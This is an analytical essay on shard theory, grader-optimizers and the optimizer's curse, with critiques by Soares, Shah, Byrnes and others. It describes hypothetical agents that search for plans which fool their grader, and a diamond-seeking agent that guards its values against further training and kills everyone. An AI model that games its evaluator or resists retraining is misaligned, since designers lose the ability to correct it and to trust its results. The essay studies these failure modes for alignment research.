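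This argument applies only to errors the agent can anticipate. If its concept of diamond wrongly includes a certain kind of glass, then whenever it imagines making that glass, it believes it is imagining diamonds, and reflection doesn't reveal the mistake. Turner would say that such an agent has different values from its designers and isn't being fooled. He compares it to a child who likes mocha when the parent prefers latte, and who isn't searching for mistakes in the parent's taste. That seems right as a description of the agent, but the designers still get glass when they wanted diamonds.

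### The optimizer's curse in numbers

Turner's case against grader-optimizers relies on the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest-scored option to be one whose score is too high. The size of the problem depends on what the errors are like. Let $V_i$ be the true value of plan $i$ and let $\varepsilon_i$ be the error in its score:

$$S_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Suppose first that every plan is worthless, so that $V_i = 0$, and that the errors follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). On average, the top score will be about 1.5 among 10 plans, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000. The chosen plan's score therefore rises as the agent considers more plans, even though its value stays at 0.

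In that example there was nothing good to find. Now suppose that true values also vary, following a standard normal distribution independent of the errors. The best-scored of 1,000 plans will score about 4.6. Value and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of that score, and the plan's true value is about 2.3. The agent is too optimistic, but it still does better than if it had considered only 100 plans, where the true value would be about 1.8. Halving every score would make its expectations accurate on average without changing which plan it picks. Turner objects that such corrections assume the agent knows how its errors are distributed, and that a wide enough search will find the places where it is wrong about that.

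The results change if the grader makes very large errors on a few plans. Suppose it gives one plan in 1,000 a score of 100, whatever the plan is worth, and scores the rest as before. The table shows the average true value of the plan with the highest score.

| Plans considered | No plan fools the grader | One in 1,000 fools it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
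| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

If some plans can fool the grader, searching through more plans helps at first but eventually loses everything it gained, because the agent almost always ends up choosing one of the plans that fool the grader.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study training that uses an inaccurate reward and penalises a policy for straying from its starting point. They show that loosening the penalty can lead to policies of ever higher true value if the reward's errors are independent of true value and light-tailed, meaning that their probability falls at least exponentially as they get larger. If the probability falls more slowly, the errors are heavy-tailed, and some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more valuable than the starting policy. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that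 future sources of reward may not.

So a large search causes disaster only if the grader's errors are heavy-tailed or the agent looks for them on purpose. Turner's argument is most convincing for agents that look on purpose. A grader-optimizer that understands its grader can construct the one plan in a thousand directly, so limiting it to ten plans doesn't prevent this. He grants that some graders are still safe. A grader that gives a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to everything else, can't be exploited. His claim concerns tasks for which the designers couldn't have written out the right plan themselves.

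A values-executor also comes across bad plans by accident. Turner says he considers at most three plans in most of his planning sessions. With the odds in the table, three plans would include one that fools the agent only 0.3% of the time, but over 1,000 such sessions the chance of at least one rises to 95%. An agent that plans often therefore depends on Turner's third claim being true, that it can recognise dangerous lines of thought and avoid them.

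Some of the evidence from people is discouraging. Critics point out that people join cults and adopt destructive ideologies, sometimes after honest attempts to answer hard questions. Each of these people did only a modest amount of searching, whereas an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does. Turner replies that in most of these cases someone else was working to persuade the victims. But he also said that the example of religion had convinced him that dangerous thoughts were more common than he had assumed.

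### Why he rejects the division into outer and inner alignment

The usual division of alignment into two problems looks less natural if an agent need not maximise a grader's score. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner criticises a plan in which designers find an objective that captures what they want extremely well, use it to train the AI, and then get the AI to care about that objective and nothing else.

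An objective that a superintelligence maximises has to correctly score every plan the superintelligence can think of. Turner is 95% confident that any such objective would give high scores to some plans that have nothing to do with its purpose. Researchers have failed to write a safe objective even for making diamonds, or for duplicating a strawberry and then doing nothing else. These tasks should have been much easier if the complexity of human values were the main obstacle, so Turner concludes that the difficulty lies in the method of having an agent maximise an objective. The method also sets two parts of one system against each other, since the agent tries to exploit errors in the objective while the designers work to make it harder to exploit.

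Turner objects to the second step because a training signal doesn't have to describe the finished goal. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, because that leads to standing. Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't need to look like the statue. On this view, designers should ask what each reward will change inside the network, though how much errors in a reward matter is partly an empirical question.

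Turner uses people as evidence against the third step. The brain has circuits that respond to things like sugar and reinforce whatever led to them, but people come to care about many other things. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to activate his reward circuits. His loyalty counts as an inner alignment failure under the distinction between outer and inner alignment. Turner argues that all human values arose through such failures, so preventing them would rule out the only process known to have produced human values. He estimates the strength of this evidence at about one bit, which doubles the odds and would raise a 50% credence in his view to 67%.

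One of Turner's own examples complicates the comparison. Doctors implanted an electrode in a woman's brain to relieve chronic pain, and she found that the stimulation was also erotic. Over the next two years she neglected her husband, children and hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Turner tells the story to show that the brain's reward system doesn't represent what people value and would be a terrible thing to maximise. But the woman had presumably cared about her family, and that concern didn't stop her once she could stimulate the circuit directly. The case therefore also counts against his expectation that an agent's existing values will protect it from this kind of behaviour.

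Turner also doubts that designers should insist on good behaviour in every conceivable situation. Suppose an AI cares about people, and its trainers tempt it to leave the laboratory without permission by making it believe that somebody outside is dying. It leaves to help, and the trainers penalise it. The update may make the AI less inclined to break out, but also less inclined to help people who are dying.

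Some people who speak of outer and inner alignment don't accept the plan that Turner attacks. He reports that Christiano, after reading a draft, said the objective need not be exact. It only has to match human interests closely enough that the agent can't predict where the two will differ in the situations that can arise. Hubinger also gave Turner a looser definition. If designers reward an agent for getting gold coins, they want an agent that cares about gold coins, and it doesn't matter that someone could have tricked the reward process with a fake video. Turner thinks this is compatible with shard theory. His criticism applies fully only to designs in which the finished agent is supposed to maximise the objective.

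A defender of the division can reply that people know how to write reward functions but not how to produce particular shards. Turner agrees that people don't know how to produce particular shards. But he says that getting an agent to adopt an objective also means producing a particular structure inside it, and nobody has described what that structure would look like. He added that he would become more pessimistic about studying how rewards shape a network if the approach led to no experimentally confirmed insights within about a year.

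### Training an agent to value diamonds

Turner also wrote a detailed story about how training might produce an agent that wants diamonds. He invented many of the details, and said so, to find the limits of his understanding.

In Turner's story, a large network first learns to predict images, text and other data that feature diamonds more than usual. Turner expects the network to form a concept of diamond much like a person's. The network then learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulations, some of whom go towards diamonds because they want them.

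Next, reinforcement learning rewards the agent for approaching a diamond and penalises it for approaching a sapphire, a group of chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. Each update strengthens whatever computation led to the reward. The network already has a concept that separates the rewarded cases from the penalised ones, so nobody has to define a diamond, and Turner expects the easiest change to be something like "if a diamond is near, approach it". The agent has to learn this early, before it knows anything about its training, so that it can't pursue diamonds merely to protect some other goal.

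The agent then moves on to harder tasks, such as playing chess and solving mazes, and each task ends with a diamond. Since all its rewards involve diamonds, the diamond shard grows more than a shard for solving mazes or winning games, and it becomes connected to the agent's planning. To make the agent want as many diamonds as possible, the designers penalise it for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average. Other shards also develop, including one for gaining power, one for reward itself and a weak one for human approval.

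Eventually the agent understands its own training and realises that further updates might weaken its interest in diamonds, which would lead it to make fewer of them. It therefore takes precautions, such as trying out an update on a copy of itself or going back to an earlier version if its values have shifted. The agent also kills everyone around this time. Turner allows this because the exercise tests only whether designers can give an agent the goal they chose, which here was diamonds.

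In the last stage, the agent resolves the conflicts between its shards. A shard for looking at diamonds might make it stop to admire a few nearby and miss its chance to get a hundred more elsewhere. If it collected the hundred first and admired the nearby ones later, it would have more diamonds and more to admire. Turner calls the general resolution of these conflicts a values handshake. Afterwards, the agent has a single utility function, a ranking of outcomes that applies in every situation.

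Turner's finished agent does have one fixed criterion, much as the defenders of wrapper-minds predict. But the agent works out this criterion for itself, using values it already has, so its designers never need to write one that a superintelligence can safely maximise. Turner is also 80% confident that it is very hard to train an agent whose final utility function covers only the quantities people usually discuss, such as the number of diamonds or of happy people. A function based on a person's values might include how often he tells jokes among friends.

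### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the story in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). He argued that training about diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that moves towards diamonds, and that adding tasks that require thought would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that his tasks do require thought and that he expects other shards to form. He also suggested that the agent might surpass the people it imitates if reinforcement learning finds better ways to combine the routines it has copied from them. Similarly, simple formulas often beat human experts, who are good at noticing what matters in a case but bad at weighing it up.

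Soares also expected an interest in diamonds to come mixed with interests in glitter, in stones cut in a certain style, or in being close to diamonds rather than in having them exist. Turner asked why these would replace an interest in diamonds instead of accompanying it. But he agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly, which he called one of the main ways the story could fail. He thought simple measures might prevent this. His penalties for approaching sapphires and shiny objects are one such attempt, though they only cover the substitutes that designers think of.

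The most serious disagreement is about what happens when the agent reflects. Soares points out that most people could not kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but a person can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people, or to care less about people in general. Similarly, someone who loves mocking a rival group and feels only slightly uneasy about it might still lose the enjoyment after thinking it over. An agent with many shards, only some of them about diamonds, could end up valuing almost anything.

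Turner answers that an agent whose decisions mostly depend on diamonds won't adopt a utility function that leads to no diamonds. He thinks the pleasure in mockery is vulnerable because it directly opposes other strong values, such as kindness, that are active when the person reflects. But a diamond shard and a staple shard would compete only for materials and energy, which the agent could divide between them. He admits that the worry remains.

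His answer assumes that the diamond shard is strong when the agent reflects, which Soares doubts. One commenter on Soares's post argued that the shards most closely tied to planning, such as those for doing science or seeking power, would have the advantage. People often treat an urge to eat ice cream as a quirk to plan around, and a reflective AI might treat its interest in diamonds the same way. Another commenter suggested rewarding the agent during reflection when it concludes in favour of diamonds. That might work, but by then the agent may understand its training well enough to give the expected answer for reasons other than valuing diamonds. A third proposed running the process a million times with different settings and learning from the agents that came closest to valuing diamonds, but conceded that the agents that looked best might just be better at lying.

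Other commenters looked for evidence in human reproduction. Evolution gave people desires that helped to spread their genes, including desires for sex and for their children's safety. Contraception lets people satisfy some of these desires without having children, and better-educated and richer people tend to have fewer children. But many people who could easily avoid having children still want them for their own sake. If an AI's interest in diamonds changed in the same way, part of it would survive, which is more than Soares predicts but not enough for Turner's story.

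Soares also objected that Turner had changed the problem. The original Arbital problem requires an agent that definitely maximises diamond, because researchers would learn how to aim a mind at a target by solving it. Turner accepts that he hasn't solved this, but he thinks it is a bad problem to work on because an agent that cares about only one quantity is very unlike what learning usually produces. He compares his proposal to the advice to use deep learning for computer vision, which was useful even though nobody could say how the resulting networks would work inside. The comparison is fair if a method only has to succeed, but it is less reassuring when a failed attempt could be fatal and nobody can look inside the network to check.

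### What could still go wrong

Turner admits that value-child can make terrible mistakes. In a correspondent's example, the boy reads some popular neuroscience, decides that brain surgery would help him concentrate, asks a friend to operate and dies. Turner agreed that this could happen and said only that the boy wasn't looking for a plan that would deceive him.

One shard can also steer an agent's thinking in ways that exploit another. Someone who wants a gold-plated laptop may start thinking about how the purchase would stimulate the economy and so help other people. His taste for luxury has in effect produced an argument that appeals to his altruism, and Turner suggests that this is what people usually call motivated reasoning. The argument has been selected for its effect on his altruism, much as a grader-optimizer selects inputs that fool its grader, although the person as a whole doesn't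 want to be fooled. Turner expects the problem to disappear once an agent has settled the conflicts between its values, but until then it could affect how those conflicts are settled.

An agent's behaviour could also change suddenly when its circumstances change. The diamond shard might dominate throughout training, but a new situation might then activate the agent's interest in power much more strongly. Turner even allows that some of the agent's values could briefly gain control and use it to rewrite the rest. A discovery about itself could have a similar effect. An agent that has always thought of itself as a robot may learn that it is a program running on many servers, and it is unclear what "being near diamonds" would then mean to it.

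The same applies to any concern for people that an AI acquires. Turner illustrates the danger with a fear of spiders, which someone might choose to remove through therapy because it is active only around spiders and doesn't serve their other values. He doesn't think all of an AI's values have to be right, but he thinks people will get nothing if the AI's concern for them is too weak.

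## The case that every planning agent contains a grader

Some of Turner's critics reply that he never got rid of the grader. Their evidence is a short program he wrote in 2022 to show how an agent that values diamonds might plan. One of its functions takes the predicted consequences of a plan and returns a number, and the program keeps changes to the plan that raise this number. If valuing diamonds works this way, then a values-executor contains a grader too, and it's unclear why Turner's warnings about grader-optimizers wouldn't apply to it.

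### A program that plans for diamonds

Turner wrote the program in pseudocode. He thought it omitted a lot, and he noted that a real agent would do many of the steps at once. The program has three main parts. The function `planModificationSample` is a learned model that proposes changes to the current plan. A world model predicts a plan's consequences, and the function `diamondShard` scores them by how many diamonds they contain.

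The agent starts with a plan to do nothing, which it predicts will produce no diamonds. It then goes through these steps:

1. The generative model proposes five changes to the current plan.
2. The agent takes the proposals one at a time, and the world model predicts what would happen if the plan were changed in that way.
3. `diamondShard` scores the prediction.
4. If the new score is higher than the current plan's, the agent adopts the change and asks for more proposals.
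5. When no proposal improves the plan, the agent carries it out.

In symbols, let $W(p)$ be the predicted consequences of plan $p$, and let $D$ be the score that `diamondShard` gives them. The agent changes $p$ into $p'$ if

$$D(W(p')) > D(W(p))$$

Suppose the current plan is to explore a cave, and the agent expects to find 3 diamonds there. The first proposal is to set off at dusk, which would reduce the number to 1, so the agent ignores it. Next comes taking an iron pickaxe, which would raise the number to 5, and the agent adopts this at once. It never looks at the remaining proposals, even if one of them would have led to 9. The program therefore improves its plan in small steps and can settle on a plan that no small change would improve, although a very different plan would be much better. (Turner's published code has a slip at this point. It predicts the consequences of the old plan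 where it should use the new one, so taken literally it would never accept a change.)

A plan may involve more planning. Turner notes in the code comments that the agent might carry out a plan to look for nearby diamonds, or to run a different kind of search for ways to improve its diamond factory. An exhaustive search for the highest score is also a plan, so `diamondShard` can reject it if the world model predicts it would lead to few diamonds.

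### Shah's objection

The program surprised the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. He thought it looked like "a bog-standard consequentialist", an ordinary agent that picks plans by their predicted results, and he had expected Turner to count such an agent as a grader-optimizer. On his reading, the loop of proposals does the optimizing and $D(W(p))$ is the grader's output. Shah argued that if the program is a grader-optimizer, then Turner has described one that could plausibly work. If it isn't, Turner should be able to say what change would make it one.

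Turner answered that using a grader doesn't make an agent a grader-optimizer. He said a grader-optimizer has a "diamond shard-shard" instead of a diamond shard. A diamond shard-shard is an influence that responds to predictions about what the agent's diamond evaluator will output.

Shah wrote out the difference in code. Both functions look something up in the predicted consequences of a plan, but they look up different things:

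$$D(W(p)) = \text{predicted number of diamonds}$$

$$D'(W(p)) = \text{predicted output of the diamond grader}$$

Shah agreed that the two agents could behave differently. An agent using $D'$ might plan to study its diamond grader and look for an input that makes the grader return an enormous number. $D$ would give that plan a low score because it doesn't produce diamonds. But both agents choose plans using the output of a predictive model, and in Turner's first description of the change, the rest of the program stayed the same. Shah also doubted that $D'$ had to lead to disaster. If the diamond grader could evaluate plans carefully and gave low scores to any that would later trick or replace it, the agent might still produce diamonds. The case against $D'$ therefore depends on a prediction that the grader will be very bad at detecting plans that would trick it.

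Shah also wanted a general definition. Turner had urged researchers to give up on any scheme that motivates an agent to get high outputs from a grader, and he thought this ruled out several existing proposals. One is the approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action an overseer would rate most highly. To support that advice, Shah said, a definition of "grader-optimizer" would have to meet three conditions:

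- It includes the systems that would plausibly come out of approval-directed agents and of schemes such as debate, in which AIs argue before a human judge, or amplification, in which people get help from AIs to judge other AIs.
- It excludes Turner's program.
- It implies a high probability of disaster, for a reason that doesn't apply equally to values-executors.

He tried out two definitions himself. The first required the grader to give high scores to plans for fooling it. This would exclude Turner's program, but it wouldn't cover approval-directed agents in general, since an overseer needn't approve of being fooled. The second required the planner to think about the grader. But Turner expects a reflective values-executor to know how its own evaluations can go wrong and to protect them, so its planner must think about them too.

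Turner called the request very reasonable but admitted he couldn't meet it. He had "remained somewhat confused" about exactly where to draw the line, so he relied on examples. His best attempts were that a grader-optimizer makes decisions mainly to maximize some evaluation, and that it plans around how the grader would evaluate an outcome, whereas other agents only use the grader's evaluation as a reason for or against a plan. He didn't think either was sufficient. These definitions depend largely on the words "mainly" and "only", and nothing in the program's code corresponds to either word.

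Turner also drew an analogy with gradient descent, which reduces the loss at each step but is very different from picking at random among all the networks with the lowest possible loss. Shah thought that picking a lowest-loss network was still a decent first approximation of what gradient descent does. Turner replied with an example from Quintin Pope: researchers can sometimes get a lower loss by training a small network to copy a larger one than by training the small network directly, which couldn't happen if direct training already found the lowest loss available. Turner is right that repeated local improvement often falls short of the best possible result. But gradient descent uses a loss function at every step, just as Turner's program uses `diamondShard`, so the analogy supports the view that the agent contains a grader. It counts only against the claim that the agent finds the highest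 score.

### Where the plans come from

Turner's most substantial answer concerned the part of the program that generates plans. He had first told Shah that replacing $D$ with $D'$ would turn the program into a grader-optimizer, but he later apologised for this answer because the generative model would have to change as well. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans, as well as judging plans differently, because each has spent years learning about the things they care about. Similarly, an agent whose training rewarded it for high outputs from a diamond grader would have learned a lot about that grader, and "study how the grader works" would be a natural plan for it to propose. An agent that had always pursued diamonds would mostly propose plans involving diamonds, though it might accidentally find one that fooled its evaluation. Turner concluded that it is a mistake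 to picture an agent as a plan generator and a grader that engineers could replace independently.

Shah didn't dispute the details but said they didn't change the conclusion. If one agent is safer because of what its training reinforced, the argument has to be about training. Turner's comparison between value-child and evaluation-child covered what each boy wants but left out how he came to want it. Shah proposed a third boy, "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that take hard work. This boy enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse marks, so his mother has still failed even though he isn't a grader-optimizer.

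Turner guessed that he and Shah mostly disagreed about how hard each approach would be. He rated giving an agent the values its designers intended as moderately hard to hard, and making it aim at a grader's output as very hard. He thought Shah would rate both as hard. Shah replied that he couldn't tell which step of Turner's argument he rejected, because he had no coherent concept that included approval-directed agents and excluded the program.

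Turner's point about the generative model identifies a real difference between agents, and it weakens the idea that one could tell a dangerous agent from a safe one by looking at the grader alone. But the program still contains a grader. Turner had said much the same in an earlier exchange, where he wrote that "shards grade and modify plans", including plans about what to think about next.

Charles Foster, who took Turner's side in a separate exchange with Shah, gave a sharper definition. Suppose an agent's grader has two parts, a world model that predicts the outcome of a plan and a rule $U$ that scores outcomes. Let $W(p)$ be the predicted outcome, as before, and let $o(p)$ be the actual outcome. Before it acts, the agent can compute $U(W(p))$ but not $U(o(p))$. A grader-optimizer wants $U(W(p))$ to be high, so it would be satisfied with a plan that makes glass if the plan caused the world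 model to predict diamonds. The other kind of agent wants $U(o(p))$ to be high and uses $U(W(p))$ as an estimate of it. It would give up time or money to make its predictions more accurate, even if that lowered the score of its favourite plan.

This definition meets Shah's second condition if Turner's program is one part of an agent that cares about real diamonds. But the program's code is the same either way, since both agents calculate $U(W(p))$ and act on it. The two agents differ only if they can consider whether their own world models might be wrong. If an agent can't do this, neither its behaviour nor its code would determine which of the two quantities it wants.

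### Having a grader and aiming at it

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, thought that Turner was running together two claims about an agent:

- **(A)** Part of the agent's algorithm comes up with plans, and another part grades them.
- **(B)** In addition, the agent's picture of the world includes a picture of its own grader, and the plans that score highly are the ones in which the pictured grader gives a high grade.

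Byrnes compares an agent's world model to a map. The agent's goals have to be somewhere on the map, because it can't plan towards something it doesn't represent. They could be in the part that shows diamonds, or in the part that shows the agent's own evaluation of diamonds. Either agent fits (A), but only the one that aims at its own evaluation fits (B).

Byrnes says that in people the grader is valence, roughly the feeling that something is a good idea. His example is someone who feels sick and has to phone a bakery to order a cake for next week. Thinking about the order makes them think about eating, which is unpleasant while they feel sick, and this counts against making the call. But they also know they will enjoy the cake when it arrives. Or they may see themselves as someone who plans ahead and isn't ruled by a passing mood, which makes the call feel worthwhile. If the favourable feelings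 are stronger, they make the call.

Byrnes considers (A) close to a tautology for people, because it amounts to little more than saying that people do what they feel motivated to do. He says he can't imagine what it would feel like for (A) to be false. (B) describes a hedonist, who thinks about how to have strongly positive feelings about his own thoughts and does whatever will produce them. Most people aren't like this. Someone who orders a cake for a friend's birthday may feel good about the idea, but they order it to please the friend. Byrnes grants that there are obvious reasons why a powerful AI of type (A) might turn into type (B), since it could discover its own grader and start aiming for high scores from it, but he doesn't think this is inevitable.

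Byrnes's two descriptions of (A) are not equivalent. One is that people do what they feel motivated to do, which may well be a tautology, since anyone who makes tea can be said to have felt like it. The other is that one part of the brain grades plans that another part produces. This is a claim about how the brain works, and it could be false. A person who brakes when a child runs into the road doesn't seem to grade several plans first. Introspection is also weak evidence about the brain's algorithm, since much planning is unconscious. Byrnes has a detailed theory of the brain that implies the stronger claim, but the theory doesn't follow from the tautology and needs its own evidence.

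Byrnes also thought that Turner's real objection was to graders that people build directly instead of letting them grow more sophisticated through learning, that judge a plan only by its eventual consequences, and that have to judge huge numbers of very strange plans. Such a grader is likely to fail badly. A better one could mark a plan down just because something about it seemed suspicious. It could also tolerate small faults, as Turner had argued a liking for candy does. Byrnes imagined a grader that compares each plan with a billion stored patterns and takes a weighted average, so that removing a few patterns would hardly change its grades. An agent that tolerates small faults may therefore still have a grader.

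Byrnes's last objection was that Turner's approach only moves a conflict "off-stage." Suppose Byrnes tries to program an AI to want diamonds as he understands them. On Turner's approach, the AI ends up wanting diamonds as the AI understands them. If the two concepts differ, the AI may find what it considers a brilliant new way to make diamonds and Byrnes considers a mistake. If the AI instead aims at a grader's output, the trouble comes from a difference between Byrnes's concept of diamonds and the way the grader scores them. Byrnes considers this the same problem. He thinks the AI that wants diamonds seems free of internal conflict only because the description leaves out the programmer.

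He is right that an agent without internal conflict can still be in conflict with its designer. But the two cases aren't quite the same, because only the AI that aims at high grades gains by looking for further errors.

Turner expected to disagree with Byrnes's comment but reported that he didn't really. He wasn't saying that designers should avoid (A), or that an AI's mind shouldn't contain it. After they talked further, he attributed the misunderstanding to his own unclear writing, and on 26 December 2022 he added a clarification to one of his essays. He wrote that he used "grader optimization" to mean that the grader's output is the main or only quantity the agent is optimizing, not simply that the optimization includes a grader.

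The clarification settles much of the dispute about the program. Turner accepts that an agent can grade plans and warns only about agents that fit (B). He did not mean his essays to show that a capable agent can do without a grader.

### What it means to improve one's own evaluator

Turner's reply to Byrnes also leaves open whether a values-executor that searches widely enough becomes a grader-optimizer. A values-executor grades its plans but knows that its grades can be wrong, and Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI alignment, described his own planning this way. The more plans he considers, the more likely he is to find an unusually good one, but also the more likely he is to mistake a bad plan for a good one and do something really bad. He thinks he can reduce this risk by deciding more carefully how many plans to consider and where to look for them, or by improving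 how he evaluates plans so that he can safely search more widely. He asked Turner whether someone who did both, and so searched through a great many plans, would at some point become a grader-optimizer.

Turner said no, because getting a high score still wouldn't be the purpose of the search. As a test, he suggested offering Dai the plan that Dai would rate highest of all possible plans. Dai might want to know what it was, but he wouldn't want to carry it out just because of its rating. A grader-optimizer would carry it out immediately. The test is useful, but it works only on an agent that understands the offer and answers honestly.

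Vivek Hebbar, another participant in the discussion, asked what Dai meant by improving his evaluation, since an evaluation can only improve relative to some standard. Hebbar proposed that the agent is loyal to an ideal utility function, $U_{\text{ideal}}$, and that its actual evaluator, $\text{Eval}$, estimates this function with rules of thumb. The agent can then use $\text{Eval}$ to rate the plan "search widely and do whatever $\text{Eval}$ rates highest". $\text{Eval}$ gives this plan a low rating because it takes into account that, given how it works, there are probably plans that it would rate very highly but that are worth little by the standard of $U_{\text{ideal}}$. For the same reason, it gives a high rating to replacing itself with a new evaluator that it expects to estimate $U_{\text{ideal}}$ more accurately.

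Dai found this tempting but didn't see how it could describe him. He doesn't know what his ideal utility function is. One candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea of what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. But Dai first came across it in a blog post, and he was already evaluating plans before then. He might also come to reject it, which would be hard to explain if he had been trying to estimate it all along. His own evaluations combine gut feeling, explicit reasoning, philosophy and answers he worked out in the past. He believes he can be fooled into misjudging a plan, because he has done things he later regretted and sees other people persuaded by propaganda. To improve his evaluations, he looks for patterns in these mistakes, works through ethical dilemmas, and talks to people he chooses with some care.

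Another participant suggested a simpler standard, which is to compare the agent's estimate of a plan before acting with its judgement of the plan afterwards. If someone convinces you that you will like coffee, and you try it and find it disgusting, your first judgement was wrong according to your second. This covers many ordinary mistakes, but later judgements aren't always better. A person who takes up an addictive drug may be pleased with the decision afterwards because the drug has changed what pleases them. The plan would count as a success by this standard, though most people would want to be protected from it.

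Turner thought that shards made the ideal function unnecessary. "It's shards all the way down, and all the way up," he wrote, meaning that a person doesn't have a sophisticated utility function to which they are loyal in addition to their crude impulses. A diamond shard can already count against ways of thinking that would lead to fewer diamonds, so the agent doesn't need a further standard.

That seems to be enough for errors of prediction. If the agent expects 100 diamonds from a plan and learns that it would get 2, the diamond shard gives it a reason to change its mind. It is less clear what happens when the agent is unsure what counts as a diamond. Shah gave the example of an AI that finds a way to save energy in its diamond factories by allowing a few impurities. With so many factories, even a 0.001% saving would be large, so the AI has reason to think hard about how impure a diamond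 can be. It already knows exactly what the stones would be like, so a better prediction won't help. It has to decide what it values, and Turner doesn't explain what would make one decision more correct than another. Hebbar does, but only by assuming a standard that Dai couldn't find in himself.

Shah used the example to argue that a grader-optimizer is in the same position. He imagined a man, Bill, whose only wish is to believe that he has made a lot of diamonds. Bill could put electrodes in his brain to produce the belief. But he might worry that the person with the electrodes would no longer be him, and study neuroscience and consciousness first to make sure. Like the AI with the factories, he is careful to avoid a mistake, judged by his own goal. Only someone who thinks Bill's goal was supposed to be diamonds would object that he is fooling himself.

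All of these accounts assume (A). Dai evaluates plans in several ways, Hebbar's agent has an explicit evaluator, and Turner's diamond shard favours some lines of thought over others. They disagree about whether there is a further standard by which the evaluator could be right or wrong. Their shared assumption is some support for the claim that planning agents contain graders, but it shows only that people find it natural to describe reflection this way, not that an agent has to work like this.

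### Why a score is always available

It is easy to prove a version of the claim that every agent contains a grader, but the proof is too easy. Consider a policy that gives each action $a$ in state $s$ a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ above zero. Choose any positive number $T$, called the temperature, and define a score for each action:

$$f(s,a) = T \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

A standard way to choose actions by score is to make the probability of each action proportional to $e^{f(s,a)/T}$, so that actions with higher scores are more likely. Using the score just defined gives

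$$\frac{e^{f(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{f(s,b)/T}} = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)} = \pi(a \mid s)$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. The agent therefore behaves exactly as if it scored every action and chose by score.

For example, suppose that on seeing ore, a purely reactive agent digs with probability 0.7, walks on with probability 0.2 and turns back with probability 0.1. At a temperature of 1, scores of about −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30 produce this behaviour. At a temperature of 10, scores ten times as large produce the same behaviour, and adding 50 to all three scores doesn't change it. The same method scores whole plans, since the probability of a series of actions also has a logarithm. If an agent always does the same thing in a given state, one can give that action a score of 1 and all others a score of 0.

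This argument applies to any agent, including one that wants diamonds, one that wants grades and an untrained network with random weights. Since a "grader" in this sense is always present, we learn nothing about an agent by finding one. The grader can't explain why the agent digs, because the score for digging is only another way of writing how likely the agent is to dig.

Many neural networks calculate numbers of this kind. The last layer of a typical policy network produces one number per action, and a fixed formula turns these numbers into probabilities. But the network may give "dig" the highest number by reacting to the sight of ore, without predicting what digging would lead to.

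Sometimes the scores do carry information about the future. Some training methods reward an agent for varying its choices as well as for doing the task. If a policy maximises that combined reward, then $T \log \pi(a \mid s)$ equals the expected future reward from action $a$, including the bonus for variety, minus a constant shared by all actions in that state. The scores then rank actions by how well they are expected to turn out. But this only describes which actions the policy favours. It would also be true of a table that listed the right probabilities for every state, and looking up an entry in a table doesn't involve evaluating anything.

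### What a real grader would have to do

The claim that an agent contains a grader is substantive only if it could be false. It would meet that standard if it required three conditions to hold together. First, the grader is a separable component, which researchers could identify and change while leaving the agent's knowledge and skills mostly intact. Second, the agent consults the grader before acting. Third, changing the grader redirects the agent's behaviour towards whatever the changed grader scores highly.

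Turner's program meets all three conditions. `diamondShard` is a separate function, and the agent calls it for every proposed change. If an engineer replaced it with a function that counted emeralds, the agent would start to keep changes that led to emeralds.

DreamerV3's critic is separable, but it fails the other two conditions. The trained agent doesn't use it to choose actions, so changing it after training wouldn't change what the agent does. The score $T \log \pi(a \mid s)$ fails because it isn't separable. The only way to change it is to change the policy, and then the new policy explains the new behaviour.

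To meet the condition about redirecting behaviour, a change to the network must make the agent pursue a different target without reducing its skill. If researchers damaged part of the network and the agent began to wander aimlessly, they would know only that the agent needed that part, which might have handled vision or memory. If they swapped the scores for diamond and coal and the agent then mined coal as skilfully as it had mined diamond, they would have good evidence of a grader.

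Real agents may meet these conditions only to some degree. If a liking for candy consists of a few thousand small rules spread through a network, researchers might have to find and change most of them together, and the rules might be mixed up with other things the agent knows. Turner's point about the generative model also matters here, because nearly all the plans proposed in an agent trained only on diamonds will be about diamonds. An emerald grader would then have to choose the best of five diamond plans, and the agent might find few emeralds until its generative model had learned to propose something else.

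How much a grader can do depends on how many plans it has to choose from. If a generative model proposes a good plan one time in a million, a perfect grader that picks from three proposals will select a good plan at most three times in a million. If half of the proposals are good, the same grader succeeds 87.5% of the time. So if an agent considers only a few plans, as Turner says he usually does, most of its success must come from the part that generates them. Shah pointed out that considering only two or three plans isn't reassuring in itself, because one would still need to know where those plans came from.

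In the extreme case, the agent produces a single plan and carries it out. If its training was good enough, 90% of its plans might be good, and it would do better than the agent with a perfect grader and three proposals of mixed quality. Such an agent could represent its goal and work out the steps in order without ever comparing the finished plan with another. A defender of the grader could reply that the agent must have preferred some steps to others while making the plan. That may be true, but the claim is trivial again if "preferred" means only that some steps were more probable. If it means that something inside the agent assessed the possible steps, researchers would have to look for that component.

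So the claim that every planning agent contains a grader is either trivial or probably too strong. It is more plausible that training on many unfamiliar situations favours agents that check their plans and reject the bad ones, because in those situations an agent can't rely on its first idea being good. We can only find out how often such training produces a separable grader by examining trained agents.

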